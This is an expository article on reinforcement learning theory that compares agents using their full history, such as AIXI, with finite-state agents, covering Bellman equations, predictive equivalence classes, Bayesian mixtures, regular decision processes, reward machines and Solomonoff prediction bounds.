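# Agents That Use Their Whole History and Agents with Finitely Many States: Which Results Survive a Memory Limit

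## The general theory of agents and the finite restriction

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly acts and receives a signal and a numerical reward from its surroundings, aiming to collect as much reward as it can over time. The most general mathematical theory of such agents puts no limit on what they remember. Each action, and each reaction of the surroundings, may depend on everything the agent has done and received since it started. The best-known agent in this theory is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Nobody can build such an agent, because every real agent runs on hardware with a fixed amount of memory. A real agent therefore has only finitely many internal states and must eventually treat some different pasts alike.

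Most theorems of the general theory concern agents with unlimited memory. Some of them hold unchanged for finite agents, others hold only approximately, and a few are false. Telling these cases apart requires exact definitions of both kinds of agent. It also requires care with the word "finite", which authors apply to environments and to ways of sorting the past as well as to agents.

### Histories, policies and value

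At each step $t$, the agent chooses an action $a_t$ from a finite set $\mathcal A$ and then receives a percept $e_t=(o_t,r_t)$ from a finite set $\mathcal E$, where $o_t$ is an observation and $r_t$ is a reward between 0 and 1. The history before step $t$ is $h=a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$. An environment $\nu$ is a function that takes a history and an action and returns a probability $\nu(e\mid h,a)$ for each possible next percept $e$. A policy $\pi$ takes a history and returns an action, or a probability $\pi(a\mid h)$ for each action. A history-based agent is one whose policy may use all of $h$.

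These definitions make almost none of the assumptions found in textbooks. The environment may change how it behaves over time, and it may not let the agent recover from a mistake. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, stress that this is much broader than the usual machine learning settings, which assume some regularity of this kind.

To compare policies one needs a measure of success. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes a reward count less for each step of delay. In the notation of Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, the value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h$ is

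$$V^\pi_\nu(h)=\mathbb E^\pi_\nu\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;h\Big].$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ only keeps the value between 0 and 1, and some authors drop it. The action value $Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)$ is the same expectation for an agent that takes action $a$ now and then follows $\pi$. The optimal value $V^*_\nu(h)$ is the highest value that any policy reaches after $h$, and a policy is optimal if it reaches this value after every history.

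Splitting the sum into the next reward and the rest gives the Bellman equations for histories:

$$Q^\pi_\nu(h,a)=\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a)\big[(1-\gamma)\,r+\gamma V^\pi_\nu(hae)\big],\qquad V^\pi_\nu(h)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid h)\,Q^\pi_\nu(h,a).$$

Here $r$ is the reward in the percept $e$, and $hae$ is the history $h$ followed by the action $a$ and the percept $e$. For optimal values, the right side of the first equation uses $V^*_\nu$, and the second equation becomes $V^*_\nu(h)=\max_a Q^*_\nu(h,a)$.

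### Why the history equation never closes

The equations resemble those of the Markov decision process (MDP), the standard textbook model. In an MDP, the agent observes the environment's current state $x$ in its percept. This state and the next action $a$ determine the probabilities $p(x',r\mid x,a)$ of the next state and reward, regardless of what happened earlier. Value therefore depends only on the current state, and the same state can occur more than once.

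Take an MDP with two states, A and B, and a single action. From A the agent receives reward 1 and moves to B; from B it receives 0 and moves to A. The Bellman equations are

$$v(A)=(1-\gamma)+\gamma\,v(B),\qquad v(B)=\gamma\,v(A).$$

The system has two equations in two unknowns, and each unknown appears on both sides. The only values that satisfy both equations are $v(A)=1/(1+\gamma)$ and $v(B)=\gamma/(1+\gamma)$.

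If we write the same process in terms of histories, the value after $h$ depends on the value one step later, which depends on the value one step after that, and the chain never returns to an earlier history. Hutter (2014), in *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, concludes that the history equation is not a self-consistency equation, because its right side always refers to a longer history than its left side. He also concludes that no learning method can rely on counting visits to a history, because no history repeats. One can still call a history a "state", as Hutter (2003) does in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, but each such state occurs at most once in the agent's life.

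An agent that knows its environment can still use the equation by brute force. All rewards from $H$ steps ahead onward carry a total weight of $\gamma^H$, so the agent can stop the calculation once that weight is negligible. Kim and Lee call the smallest sufficient $H$ the effective horizon. With $\gamma=0.9$ and a tolerance of one percent, it is 44 steps. If there are two actions and four percepts, the agent must then consider $8^{44}$, or about $5\times10^{39}$, possible continuations.

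### The universal Bayesian agent

An agent that does not know its environment cannot learn about it by averaging over repeated visits to the same history, because no history occurs twice. It therefore needs hypotheses that relate one history to another. The universal Bayesian agent uses computer programs as these hypotheses.

The construction starts with a class of environments, roughly all those that a program can simulate. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, define the class exactly as every environment whose probabilities some program can approximate from below. The class includes defective environments, where the probabilities of the next percept add up to less than one because the program may run forever without producing a percept. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, explain that these environments are kept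 because no algorithm can tell the defective programs from the sound ones. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) treats the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies, while Wyeth and Hutter find it just as natural to treat it as ignorance about what comes next.

Every environment $\nu$ in the class starts with a positive weight that shrinks with the length of its description. The usual choice is $w_\nu=2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$, so each extra bit halves the weight. None of these programs is the beginning of another, so by Kraft's inequality the weights sum to at most one. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses a variant that adds up contributions from all the machines that compute $\nu$, so an environment with many descriptions gets slightly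 more weight.

The agent predicts with the mixture $\xi$, the weighted average of all these environments, and revises the weights after each percept:

$$\xi(e\mid h,a)=\sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\,\nu(e\mid h,a),\qquad w_\nu(hae)=w_\nu(h)\,\frac{\nu(e\mid h,a)}{\xi(e\mid h,a)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule. An environment that gave the actual percept a higher probability than the average did gains weight, and the others lose.

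A class of two environments shows how the mixture learns. In the first environment a lamp always lights up, and in the second it lights up with probability 1/2. Let the first have weight 1/3 and the second 2/3. After the lamp has lit up three times, the first weight has grown to $\frac{1/3}{1/3+(2/3)(1/8)}=4/5$, and the mixture gives a fourth light the probability $4/5+\frac12\cdot\frac15=0.9$. If the lamp stays dark even once, the first weight drops to zero and stays there. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) likewise describes AIXI's learning as the elimination of programs that the history contradicts.

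The choice of action follows from the mixture. Since $\xi$ is itself an environment, the Bellman equations apply to it, and the agent takes

$$\pi^*_\xi(h)=\arg\max_a Q^*_\xi(h,a).$$

For any class and any weights this defines a Bayesian agent. AIXI is the case of the class and the weights above. For an agent with a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps and no discounting, Hutter writes the whole definition in one line. At step $k$ the action is

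$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,[\,r_k+\dots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=e_1\dots e_m}2^{-\ell(q)}.$$

It is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal computer, $q$ a program and $\ell(q)$ its length in bits. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that output exactly these percepts when given these actions, so a program inconsistent with the past contributes nothing. The bracket is the reward still to come. The maxima and sums alternate because the agent chooses and the environment responds at each step until the end. Random environments need no separate treatment, since they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

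AIXI's plan accounts for future updates to the weights, so it already includes the benefit of gaining information. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI needs no separate bonus for exploring. It tries an uncertain action when it expects the information to increase later reward. The optimality theorems address how well this works in an unknown environment. Kim and Lee constructed another universal agent, AIQI, which predicts its own future reward directly, without a model of the environment. It also uses the entire history.

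No computer can run AIXI. In 2012 Hutter described the actions in the one-line formula as limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, although nobody can tell when it has settled. Leike and Hutter proved that the actions are not even limit-computable in the usual version, which has an endless, discounted future. One obstacle is that a program may never find out whether two actions are exactly tied. Another is that the customary definition of value is conditional on the environment producing output forever. An agent is limit-computable if it accepts any action within a small margin of the best and its value is defined recursively, step by step.

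Even if AIXI were computable, it would still need unbounded memory, because it stores its whole history. With two actions and four percepts, the record grows by three bits per step. Storing the weights instead of the history does not solve the problem, even in the lamp example. After $n$ lights in a row, the first environment has weight $1/(1+2^{1-n})$, which is different for every $n$, so an agent with finitely many states cannot store all these weights exactly.

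### The finite-state agent

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, define the agent that takes the place of this ideal. A finite-state agent is a tuple $(\mathcal S,s_1,u,\pi)$: a finite set of agent states, a start state, an update rule and an action rule. At each step the agent draws its action from $\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)$, receives a percept, and moves to

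$$s_{t+1}=u(s_t,a_t,e_t).$$

Nothing else of the past reaches the next decision.

A small example has two states, L and R, and a reward of 0 or 1 as its only percept. In state L the agent pulls a left lever, in state R a right one. After a reward of 1 it keeps its state; after a 0 it switches. If the rewards happen to be 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, the run looks like this:

| Step | State | Action | Reward | Next state |
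|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L | left | 1 | L |
| 2 | L | left | 0 | R |
| 3 | R | right | 0 | L |
| 4 | L | left | 1 | L |
| 5 | L | left | 1 | L |
| 6 | L | left | 0 | R |

There are 64 possible reward sequences of length six. The agent ends in L if the sequence has an even number of zeros and in R if it has an odd number, so it remembers only whether that number was even or odd.

The definition covers more agents than the toy example suggests. Abel and colleagues count everything inside the agent as part of its state, including parameters, network weights, stored examples, and even the rules by which it changes its parameters. Learning is then movement from one agent state to another. A machine with $n$ bits of memory has at most $2^n$ states, which is a huge but finite number for any real computer. On this reading, the definition covers every agent that anyone has implemented without a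 source of random bits, including DeepMind's game-playing systems DQN and MuZero. Abel and colleagues note that their deterministic update rule loses some generality, since a random one could do more.

One simple way to build a finite-state agent is to give it a window, a memory that holds only the last $k$ steps. The update rule drops the oldest step and appends the newest. The lever-switching agent has a window with $k=1$, since its last action and the reward for it determine its next action. Even a short window can need many states. With two actions and four percepts, a window of ten steps needs $8^{10}$ states, more than a billion.

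Agents that remember only a fixed window of recent steps are also weaker than finite-state agents in general. Suppose a lamp flashes red or green once and, after a delay, a bell rings. The agent must then turn left if the flash was red and right if it was green. Five agent states are enough: one for before the flash, one for waiting after red, one for waiting after green, and one for each turn. No fixed window works for every delay, because after a long enough wait it no longer includes the flash.

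### Finite environments, finite groupings, finite memories

Every finite-state agent is also a history-based agent, since running $u$ along a history determines the agent's state. The reverse is false, and it remains false under either of the two other common finiteness assumptions.

One of these assumptions concerns the environment. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the environment has a state $x$ that the agent does not see. Given an action, a rule $p(x',e\mid x,a)$ determines the odds of the next hidden state and the percept. All that the history can tell the agent about the hidden state is in the belief state $b_h(x)$, the probability of each $x$ given $h$. After an action $a$ and a percept $e$ the belief becomes

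$$b_{hae}(x')=\frac{\sum_x b_h(x)\,p(x',e\mid x,a)}{\sum_{x,x''}b_h(x)\,p(x'',e\mid x,a)}.$$

The agent can compute its new belief from the old belief, the action and the percept, so the belief can replace the history. A POMDP with infinitely many hidden states can represent any environment, because the history itself can serve as the hidden state. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017) therefore write the general problem as a POMDP from the start in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. Requiring the set of hidden states to be finite does restrict which environments can be represented.

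The finite restriction is weaker than one might hope. Suppose a machine has two levers and two equally likely hidden states that never change. In one state, the left lever pays 1 with probability 2/3 and the right lever pays 1 with probability 1/3. In the other state, these probabilities are swapped. A payout on the left or a blank on the right doubles the odds that left is better, and any other result halves them. If $d$ is the number of results favoring left minus the number favoring right, the odds are $2^d$. Both levers are equally informative, so the best policy pulls left when $d$ is positive and right when it is negative.

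No finite-state agent can follow this policy. Suppose one with $N$ states could, and consider $N+1$ histories that lead to $d=0,2,4,\dots,2N$. Two of them must leave the agent in the same state, say those with $d=i$ and $d=j$, where $j\geq i+2$. After $i+1$ more signals for right, $d$ is $-1$ in the first case, so the agent should pull right, and at least $1$ in the second, so it should pull left. But the agent is still in the same state in both cases, so it cannot follow the policy in both. An agent may therefore need infinitely many states to act exactly optimally in an environment with only two, though the reward at stake may be tiny.

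In a finite MDP, the current state determines the best action, so an agent that knows the MDP needs only one agent state for each environment state. An agent that has to learn the MDP by counting how often each transition occurs must store counts that grow without limit.

The other assumption concerns the feature map $\phi$, which assigns each history to a state. Hutter takes the set of states to be finite and preferably small, but a map with few values can still require unbounded memory to compute. For example, let $\phi(h)$ be 1 if the number of steps so far is a perfect square and 0 otherwise. This map has only two values, but an agent with finite memory cannot compute it. Suppose the agent has a single action and receives the same percept at every step. Its next state then depends only on its present one, so its states eventually repeat in a cycle. The gaps between squares keep growing,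 so no cycle can match them. An agent with a clock, meaning access to the number of the current step, could easily compute $\phi$.

The map is not updatable, meaning that its present value, the action and the new percept do not determine its next value. Abel and colleagues point out that, in general, update rules form a strictly smaller set than maps from histories to states. Conversely, every finite-state agent defines a finite, updatable feature map, which sends each history to the agent state it leads to.

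An agent's finite memory does not limit how many states its environment can have. For example, the two-state lever agent could act in an environment that rewards the left lever when the next binary digit of π is 0 and the right lever when it is 1. The digits never settle into a repeating pattern, so this environment needs infinitely many states. A short program produces them, and AIXI would give that program substantial weight from the start. The lever agent would still have only two states and switch levers after every zero reward.

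### Limits on computing time

Limits on computation differ from limits on memory, although authors often use the word "bounded" for both. Hutter designed AIXItl to be a computable agent. It considers only programs of length at most $l$, runs each for at most $t$ steps per cycle, and admits only those for which it has found a proof that they never overestimate their own expected future reward. In each cycle it follows the program with the highest estimate. Each cycle takes time of the order $t\cdot2^l$.

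Each program in AIXItl still receives the complete history, one percept at a time, and resumes where it stopped in the previous cycle. The amount it stores on its work tape can grow without bound. For example, a program that writes one new mark per cycle uses almost no time in each cycle and never returns to an earlier configuration. AIXItl is therefore not a finite-state agent, despite its limits.

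Hutter regards separating the data an agent needs from the computing time it needs as one of the insights that made the theory possible, and illustrates it with encryption. To decipher an RSA message given the public key, AIXI would need few interactions, because the rule that undoes the encryption has a short description, but the calculation includes finding the prime factors of a huge number. Memory is a third resource, and an agent can need little memory but a lot of computing time. An agent with a hundred bits of memory has at most $2^{100}$ states, but the definition allows an update rule that takes a million years to evaluate.

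## When histories can be grouped into states without loss

A finite-state agent loses nothing by treating two histories alike if they lead to the same future whatever the agent does afterwards. The number of different futures that an environment's histories can lead to therefore determines how much memory exact prediction takes.

### Predictive equivalence

Take an environment $\nu$ and a history $h$, and number the coming actions and percepts from 1. If the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_n$, the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_n$ follow with probability

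$$\nu(e_{1:n}\mid h,a_{1:n})=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\nu(e_i\mid h\,a_1e_1\dots a_{i-1}e_{i-1},\,a_i).$$

Two histories $h$ and $h'$ are predictively equivalent, written $h\sim h'$, if $\nu(e_{1:n}\mid h,a_{1:n})=\nu(e_{1:n}\mid h',a_{1:n})$ for every $n$ and for all actions and percepts. The two histories may have different lengths. The relation divides all histories that can occur into classes.

This grouping is updatable. Suppose $h\sim h'$, and let the action $a$ and a percept $e$ of positive probability follow each of them. Then

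$$\nu(e_{1:n}\mid hae,a_{1:n})=\frac{\nu(e\,e_{1:n}\mid h,\,a\,a_{1:n})}{\nu(e\mid h,a)}.$$

Replacing $h$ with $h'$ changes neither the numerator nor the denominator, so $hae\sim h'ae$. The old class, the action and the percept therefore determine the new class. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (Barnett and Crutchfield, 2014) gives this proof for communication channels with memory, where inputs correspond to actions and outputs to percepts.

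A finite-state description of the environment consists of a finite set of states, a start state, a rule that takes a state, an action and a percept to the next state, and a probability $p(e\mid s,a)$ for each next percept, which must agree exactly with $\nu$. Such a description exists if and only if the number of classes is finite. If it is finite, the classes can serve as the states. Conversely, any two histories that lead to the same state have the same future, so an exact description has at least as many states as there are classes.

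### The same idea in other fields

The argument closely follows the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about finite automata. A finite automaton reads a string letter by letter, then accepts or rejects it. A language is a set of strings, and two beginnings $x$ and $y$ are equivalent if, for every continuation $z$, the strings $xz$ and $yz$ are either both in the language or both outside it. A finite automaton can recognize the language exactly when there are finitely many equivalence classes of beginnings, and the smallest such automaton has one state per class.

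However, an automaton only accepts or rejects its input, while a class of histories determines a probability for every possible future. This difference matters when states are hidden. If an automaton can move to any of several states on the same letter, an observer can track the set of states it might be in, and $n$ states have only $2^n$ subsets. In a random environment, the observer must track the probability of each state, and these probabilities can take infinitely many values.

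Computational mechanics, a theory of structure in random processes, calls the classes causal states. In its basic form, the theory has no actions and groups the infinite pasts of a process whose statistics never change. *Computational Mechanics*, by Cosma Shalizi and James Crutchfield, proves that causal states are minimal in the sense that any other summary of the past that predicts equally well also determines the causal state, apart from exceptions of probability zero. Barnett and Crutchfield extended this result to processes with inputs. An agent that starts at step 1 has only a finite past, and finite pasts can add transient states, which a process may leave and never return to. For example, a finite record of coin tosses leaves some uncertainty about the coin's bias, which an infinite record would remove.

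Control theory uses a weaker condition than exact prediction of every percept. In *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs*, Sinha and Mahajan (2024) call an agent state an information state if, together with the action, it determines the expected reward and the probabilities of the next agent state. Suppose an agent chooses between two levers with fixed odds of reward while a screen shows the binary digits of π one by one. Predicting the screen exactly requires infinitely many classes, but a single information state is enough for choosing a lever, because the screen does not affect the reward. The belief state of a POMDP is also an information state, while a finite window in general is not. Sinha and Mahajan present a theorem that an agent loses no value by basing its actions on an information state instead of the full history.

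### Two classes, a counter and a hidden state

One of Barnett and Crutchfield's channels can depend on inputs arbitrarily far back, yet it needs only two states of memory. At each step, the agent enters a bit and the channel returns one. If the number of ones entered since the last zero is even, the channel returns the agent's bit unchanged; if it is odd, the channel returns a random bit. Histories therefore fall into two classes, even and odd. Entering a zero always leads to the even class, and entering a one switches between the two. But no fixed window of recent steps is long enough to identify the class every time. If the agent has entered and received only ones for the last $k$ steps, those steps fit both an even and an odd count.

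Other environments require a counter with no upper limit. Suppose the agent can put a token into a box or try to take one out, and receives 1 for each token it takes out and 0 for each attempt when the box is empty. Suppose also that one history consists of $m$ deposits and another of $n$ deposits, where $m<n$. If the agent then tries to take out $m+1$ tokens, the last attempt gives 0 after the first history and 1 after the second. Each number of deposits therefore needs its own class, even though the environment is deterministic and a very short program can simulate it.

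Even an environment with two hidden states can have infinitely many classes. In another channel from Barnett and Crutchfield, the hidden state is A or B. In A, the channel returns the agent's bit unchanged and then stays in A or moves to B, each with probability 1/2. In B, with equal probability it either returns the bit unchanged and stays in B, or flips the bit and moves to A. A flipped bit therefore reveals that the channel is now in A. Let $b_n$ be the probability of B after $n$ unchanged bits since the last flip. By Bayes' rule,

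$$b_{n+1}=\frac{1/2}{(1-b_n)/2+1/2}=\frac{1}{2-b_n},\qquad b_0=0,$$

so $b_n=n/(n+1)$. The belief passes through 0, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on without ever repeating until the next flip. The next bit comes back flipped with probability $b_n/2$, which is different for every $n$, so each $n$ has its own class.

There are infinitely many classes because an unchanged bit in state A does not determine the next hidden state. If the agent knew the starting state, and if each hidden state, action and percept together determined the next hidden state, there could be no more classes than hidden states. Crutchfield and Marzen (2015), in *Signatures of Infinity*, note that finite models that fail the second condition typically have uncountably many causal states, and that accurate prediction then takes a growing amount of memory.

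Infinitely many classes can still be easy to approximate. In this channel, class $n$ occurs in a fraction $(n+1)/2^{n+2}$ of steps in the long run, so runs of ten or more unchanged bits account for only about 0.6 percent of steps. Barnett and Crutchfield calculate that the class contains 2.71 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for the hidden state. How much reward an agent loses by approximating the classes depends on the environment.

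### Why mixtures rarely have finitely many classes

The two-lever machine whose hidden state never changes is a Bayesian mixture of two environments. In each environment, past events don't affect payouts, so there is only one class, but the mixture has infinitely many, one for each value of the odds $2^d$. Most mixtures behave this way, so exact Bayesian prediction can require unlimited memory even when every environment the agent considers possible is simple.

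The proof is short. Let $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ be environments with $N_1$ and $N_2$ classes. After a history $h$, let $w$ be the current weight of $\nu_1$, and let $c_1$ and $c_2$ be the classes of $h$ in the two environments. For given actions, the mixture assigns a sequence of future percepts $F$ the probability

$$w\,\nu_1(F\mid c_1)+(1-w)\,\nu_2(F\mid c_2).$$

If $c_1$ and $c_2$ give some $F$ different probabilities, this expression changes whenever $w$ does, so histories with the same $c_1$ and $c_2$ but different $w$ belong to different classes of the mixture. Suppose $w$ takes infinitely many values at histories after which the two environments still make different predictions. Because there are only $N_1N_2$ pairs of classes, at least one pair occurs with infinitely many of these weights, so the mixture has infinitely many classes. If $w$ takes only finitely many values at those histories,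 the mixture has finitely many classes.

Each percept multiplies the odds between the environments by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it, so the odds usually keep reaching new values. Crutchfield (2025), in *Way More Than the Sum of Their Parts*, works through the typical case and some exceptions, one of which mixes a process that produces only ones with a process that alternates between zeros and ones. Two symbols are always enough to tell them apart, so the weights soon stop changing. In general, a mixture of finitely many deterministic finite-state environments has finitely many classes, because each percept either fits an environment perfectly or eliminates it.

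Another exception mixes two random processes. The first never produces two zeros in a row, and the second never produces two ones in a row. When either digit is allowed, both are equally likely. Both processes remain possible only while the sequence alternates, and during that time the evidence favors first one and then the other by a factor of two, so the odds return to earlier values. This mixture has nine states. But Crutchfield regards such cases as special. In a mixture of two coins, one landing heads with probability 1/4 and the other with probability 3/4, each difference between the numbers of heads and tails has its own class, as in the two-lever machine. Crutchfield also mixed ten simple binary processes with only 17 states in total, and the states of the mixture formed a fractal pattern.

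With a coin of completely unknown bias, one number is no longer enough. Let every bias between 0 and 1 be equally likely at first. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, use this case to explain the memory of a Bayesian predictor. After $H$ heads and $T$ tails, the next toss is heads with probability

$$p=\frac{H+1}{H+T+2}.$$

The state must record the number of heads and the number of tails but not their order, so head-tail and tail-head lead to the same state. Before any toss, and after one head and one tail, the next toss is heads with probability 1/2. But the next two tosses are both heads with probability $\frac12\cdot\frac23=\frac13$ in the first case and $\frac12\cdot\frac35=\frac{3}{10}$ in the second.

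The same comparison works for any two pairs of counts. After $H$ heads and $T$ tails, the probability of heads is $p=(H+1)/(H+T+2)$, and one more head raises it to $q=(H+2)/(H+T+3)$. Together these equations give $H+T+2=(1-q)/(q-p)$, so $p$ and $q$ determine the total number of tosses and therefore both counts. Each pair of counts thus has its own class. There are $t+1$ classes after $t$ tosses, so no finite number is enough for all $t$.

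Ortega and colleagues also trained a small recurrent neural network, with 20 memory cells, to predict sequences of ten tosses of coins with random bias. Its memory states formed a grid that closely resembled the grid of counts, although nobody had programmed it to count. Its accuracy on sequences longer than those it was trained on depended on how well it generalized, as one would expect of a network that cannot store every pair of counts.

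The number of classes does not measure how much useful information the past contains. In the mixture of two coins, the past contains at most one bit about the future, which is the identity of the coin. If the bias can be any number between 0 and 1, the amount of information has no upper limit. Crutchfield and Marzen show that $M$ past tosses then contain $\frac12\log_2\frac{MN}{M+N}$ bits about the next $N$ tosses, up to an additive constant. If $M$ and $N$ are equal, quadrupling both adds about one bit. A finite memory can therefore preserve nearly all the useful information in the two-coin case, but not when the bias can take any value.

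AIXI's mixture of all computable environments also has infinitely many classes. Suppose it had only $N$, and that the environment sends a 1 at every step whose number is a perfect square and a 0 at every other step, whatever the agent does. Because this environment is computable, the mixture eventually predicts every percept with probability close to 1. If the agent then repeats one action throughout a gap of more than $2N$ steps between squares, the inputs are constant, so the classes must enter a cycle, and the class just before the next square must have occurred earlier in the gap. The mixture would have to predict 0 at the earlier time and 1 at the later one, which is impossible because the same class gives the same prediction.

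### When the grouped process is an MDP

For choosing actions, the purpose of a grouping is to replace the history equation, which never closes, with the solvable equations of an MDP. Let $\phi$ be a feature map. The probability that the next state is $s'$ and the next reward is $r$ is

$$\nu_\phi(s',r\mid h,a)=\sum_{e}\nu(e\mid h,a),$$

where the sum includes every percept $e$ with reward $r$ for which $\phi(hae)=s'$. The grouped process is an MDP if this probability is the same for all histories in the same state, so that one can write it as $p(s',r\mid s,a)$ with $s=\phi(h)$.

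Hutter proves two theorems about this case. First, if a policy acts identically on all histories in the same state, its value after $h$ equals its value in the MDP at $\phi(h)$. Second, the optimal values also agree, $Q^*_\nu(h,a)=q^*(\phi(h),a)$, so a policy that is optimal in the small MDP is optimal in the original environment.

To prove the second theorem, let $\delta$ be the largest difference between $Q^*_\nu(h,a)$ and $q^*(\phi(h),a)$ over all histories and actions (strictly speaking, the supremum). Taking the maximum over actions cannot increase the difference, so $V^*_\nu(h)$ and $v^*(\phi(h))$ also differ by at most $\delta$. Now substitute this into the history equation:

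$$\begin{aligned}
Q^*_\nu(h,a)&=\sum_e\nu(e\mid h,a)\big[(1-\gamma)r+\gamma V^*_\nu(hae)\big]\\
&=\sum_{s',r}p(s',r\mid s,a)\big[(1-\gamma)r+\gamma v^*(s')\big]\pm\gamma\delta\\
&=q^*(s,a)\pm\gamma\delta.
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\pm$ means "up to an error of at most". The largest difference is thus at most $\gamma\delta$, so $\delta\leq\gamma\delta$. Since $\gamma<1$, $\delta$ must be zero. The same argument works for the first theorem, with the policy's own action in place of the maximum.

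The proof works for any number of states, so it covers the counts for a lever with unknown odds and the beliefs in a POMDP, where the resulting MDP may be infinite. It also does not require $\phi$ to be updatable, so a finite-state agent may be unable to track the state of even a very small MDP. For example, suppose the agent sees a random bit at every step and earns 1 for entering the same bit, except at steps whose number is a perfect square, when it earns 1 for entering the opposite bit. Let $\phi(h)$ be the bit that earns the reward. The grouped process is an MDP with two equally likely states, and the optimal policy is to enter $\phi(h)$. But no finite-state agent can follow this policy, because none can recognize all the squares.

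The predictive classes avoid this problem. They are updatable, and they always form an MDP because they predict the next percept. If there are finitely many classes, an agent that knows the environment can use one agent state per class and lose nothing compared with a history-based agent. Hutter then relaxes the MDP condition by grouping histories according to the value of actions.

### Regular decision processes

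In 2019, Ronen Brafman and Giuseppe De Giacomo proposed regular decision processes, a class of environments that always have such a finite description. In these environments, the next observation and reward may depend on the whole history, but only through properties that a finite automaton can track. *Tractable Offline Learning of Regular Decision Processes* (2024) illustrates this with the T-maze, a version of the lamp-and-bell problem in which a signal at the start of a corridor tells the agent which way to turn at the end.

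The channel that tracks an even or odd count is a regular decision process. The box of tokens and the channel with two hidden states are not, because each has infinitely many classes of histories. A process with finitely many hidden states can still have infinitely many classes, because the classes depend on what an observer can work out from actions and percepts.

*Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes* (2021) describes an agent that does not know the automaton in advance. The agent learns a probabilistic automaton from experience, converts it into an MDP and solves the MDP. The final policy uses the history to track the automaton's current state and looks up the action for that state. This policy needs only finite memory, but learning it may need more. If a Bayesian agent is uncertain which of several regular decision processes it is in, it predicts with a mixture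 of them, and this mixture is usually not regular.

### Goals that depend on the past

Because percepts include rewards, the predictive classes also depend on what the agent is rewarded for. Suppose a robot moves among 12 squares and sees only where it is. If it earns a reward whenever it stands on a certain square, its location is a sufficient state. If it earns the reward only after picking up a parcel from another square, it must also remember whether it has done so, which gives up to 24 states.

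Fahiem Bacchus, Craig Boutilier and Adam Grove studied decision processes with history-dependent rewards in 1996. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) considers rewards that are regular functions of the history. A reward machine computes such rewards. It is a finite automaton that reads the states and actions as they occur and outputs a reward at each step. The robot's machine needs one state for "no parcel yet" and one for "parcel collected". If the environment without its rewards has $m$ classes and the reward machine has $n$ states, the pairs of class and machine state form an exact description with at most $mn$ states. *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs* (2020) shows how an agent can learn an unknown reward machine with a classic algorithm for learning automata.

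Some goals are impossible to express without such memory. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) studied rewards that depend only on the current state, the action and the next state in a finite environment. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of sequences of states and actions. For each definition, they proved that there are tasks no such reward can express.

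One of their examples has two states and two actions, and a policy is acceptable if it chooses a different action in each state. The reward would have to make both acceptable policies optimal and the other two worse. But if both acceptable policies are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, since each policy uses a different one there. A policy that always chooses the same action is then optimal as well. Another example is the instruction to keep moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

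Abel and colleagues tested how often such tasks arise by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, 200 for each setting. In nearly all settings, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward of this kind. The share of expressible tasks fell as the acceptable policies became more different from one another. An algorithm based on linear programming can check a given task in polynomial time, either finding a suitable reward or establishing that none exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, a follow-up from 2024, derives necessary and sufficient conditions for three further kinds of goals: those with several objectives, those that take risk into account, and those about what remains possible for the agent.

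Abel and colleagues left rewards that depend on history for later work, but a reward machine can express the reward in the grid example. It stores the direction of the first move and gives a reward of 1 for every later move in that direction. The machine has five states, one for the start and one for each of the four directions, so an exact description of a 12-square grid may need up to 60 states. An agent that always moves left needs only one state to earn the highest possible reward, but it would have to remember more to predict that reward.

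## Predicting a sequence with finitely many states

An agent that must predict exactly needs one state for each class of histories, and often no finite number is enough. A weaker standard is to count wrong guesses. In the simplest setting, a predictor takes no actions and only guesses each bit of an infinite sequence $x=x_1x_2x_3\dots$ before it appears. On some sequences, every finite-state predictor does no better than chance in the long run, although a short program could predict every bit. But there is a single predictor with growing memory that does at least as well in the long run as any finite-state predictor on every sequence.

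### Errors and program length

Ray Solomonoff's predictor, from the 1960s, is the universal Bayesian agent without the actions. It weights and eliminates programs as AIXI does, then guesses whichever next bit has more of the remaining weight. When predicting a sequence $x$, it makes at most $K(x)$ errors, where $K(x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $x$. Leike and Hutter (2015) give this bound in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

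The proof tracks the total weight of the remaining programs, which is at most 1 at the start. Whenever the predictor errs, the programs that predicted the wrong bit held at least half of the weight behind the two possible bits, and the predictor discards them. After $j$ errors, at most $2^{-j}$ remains. The shortest program for $x$ has weight $2^{-K(x)}$ and is never discarded, so $j$ cannot exceed $K(x)$.

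The predictor therefore makes at most 100 errors on a sequence with a 100-bit program, even over a billion steps. Choosing a different universal computer changes the bound by a constant. Like AIXI, the predictor is not computable.

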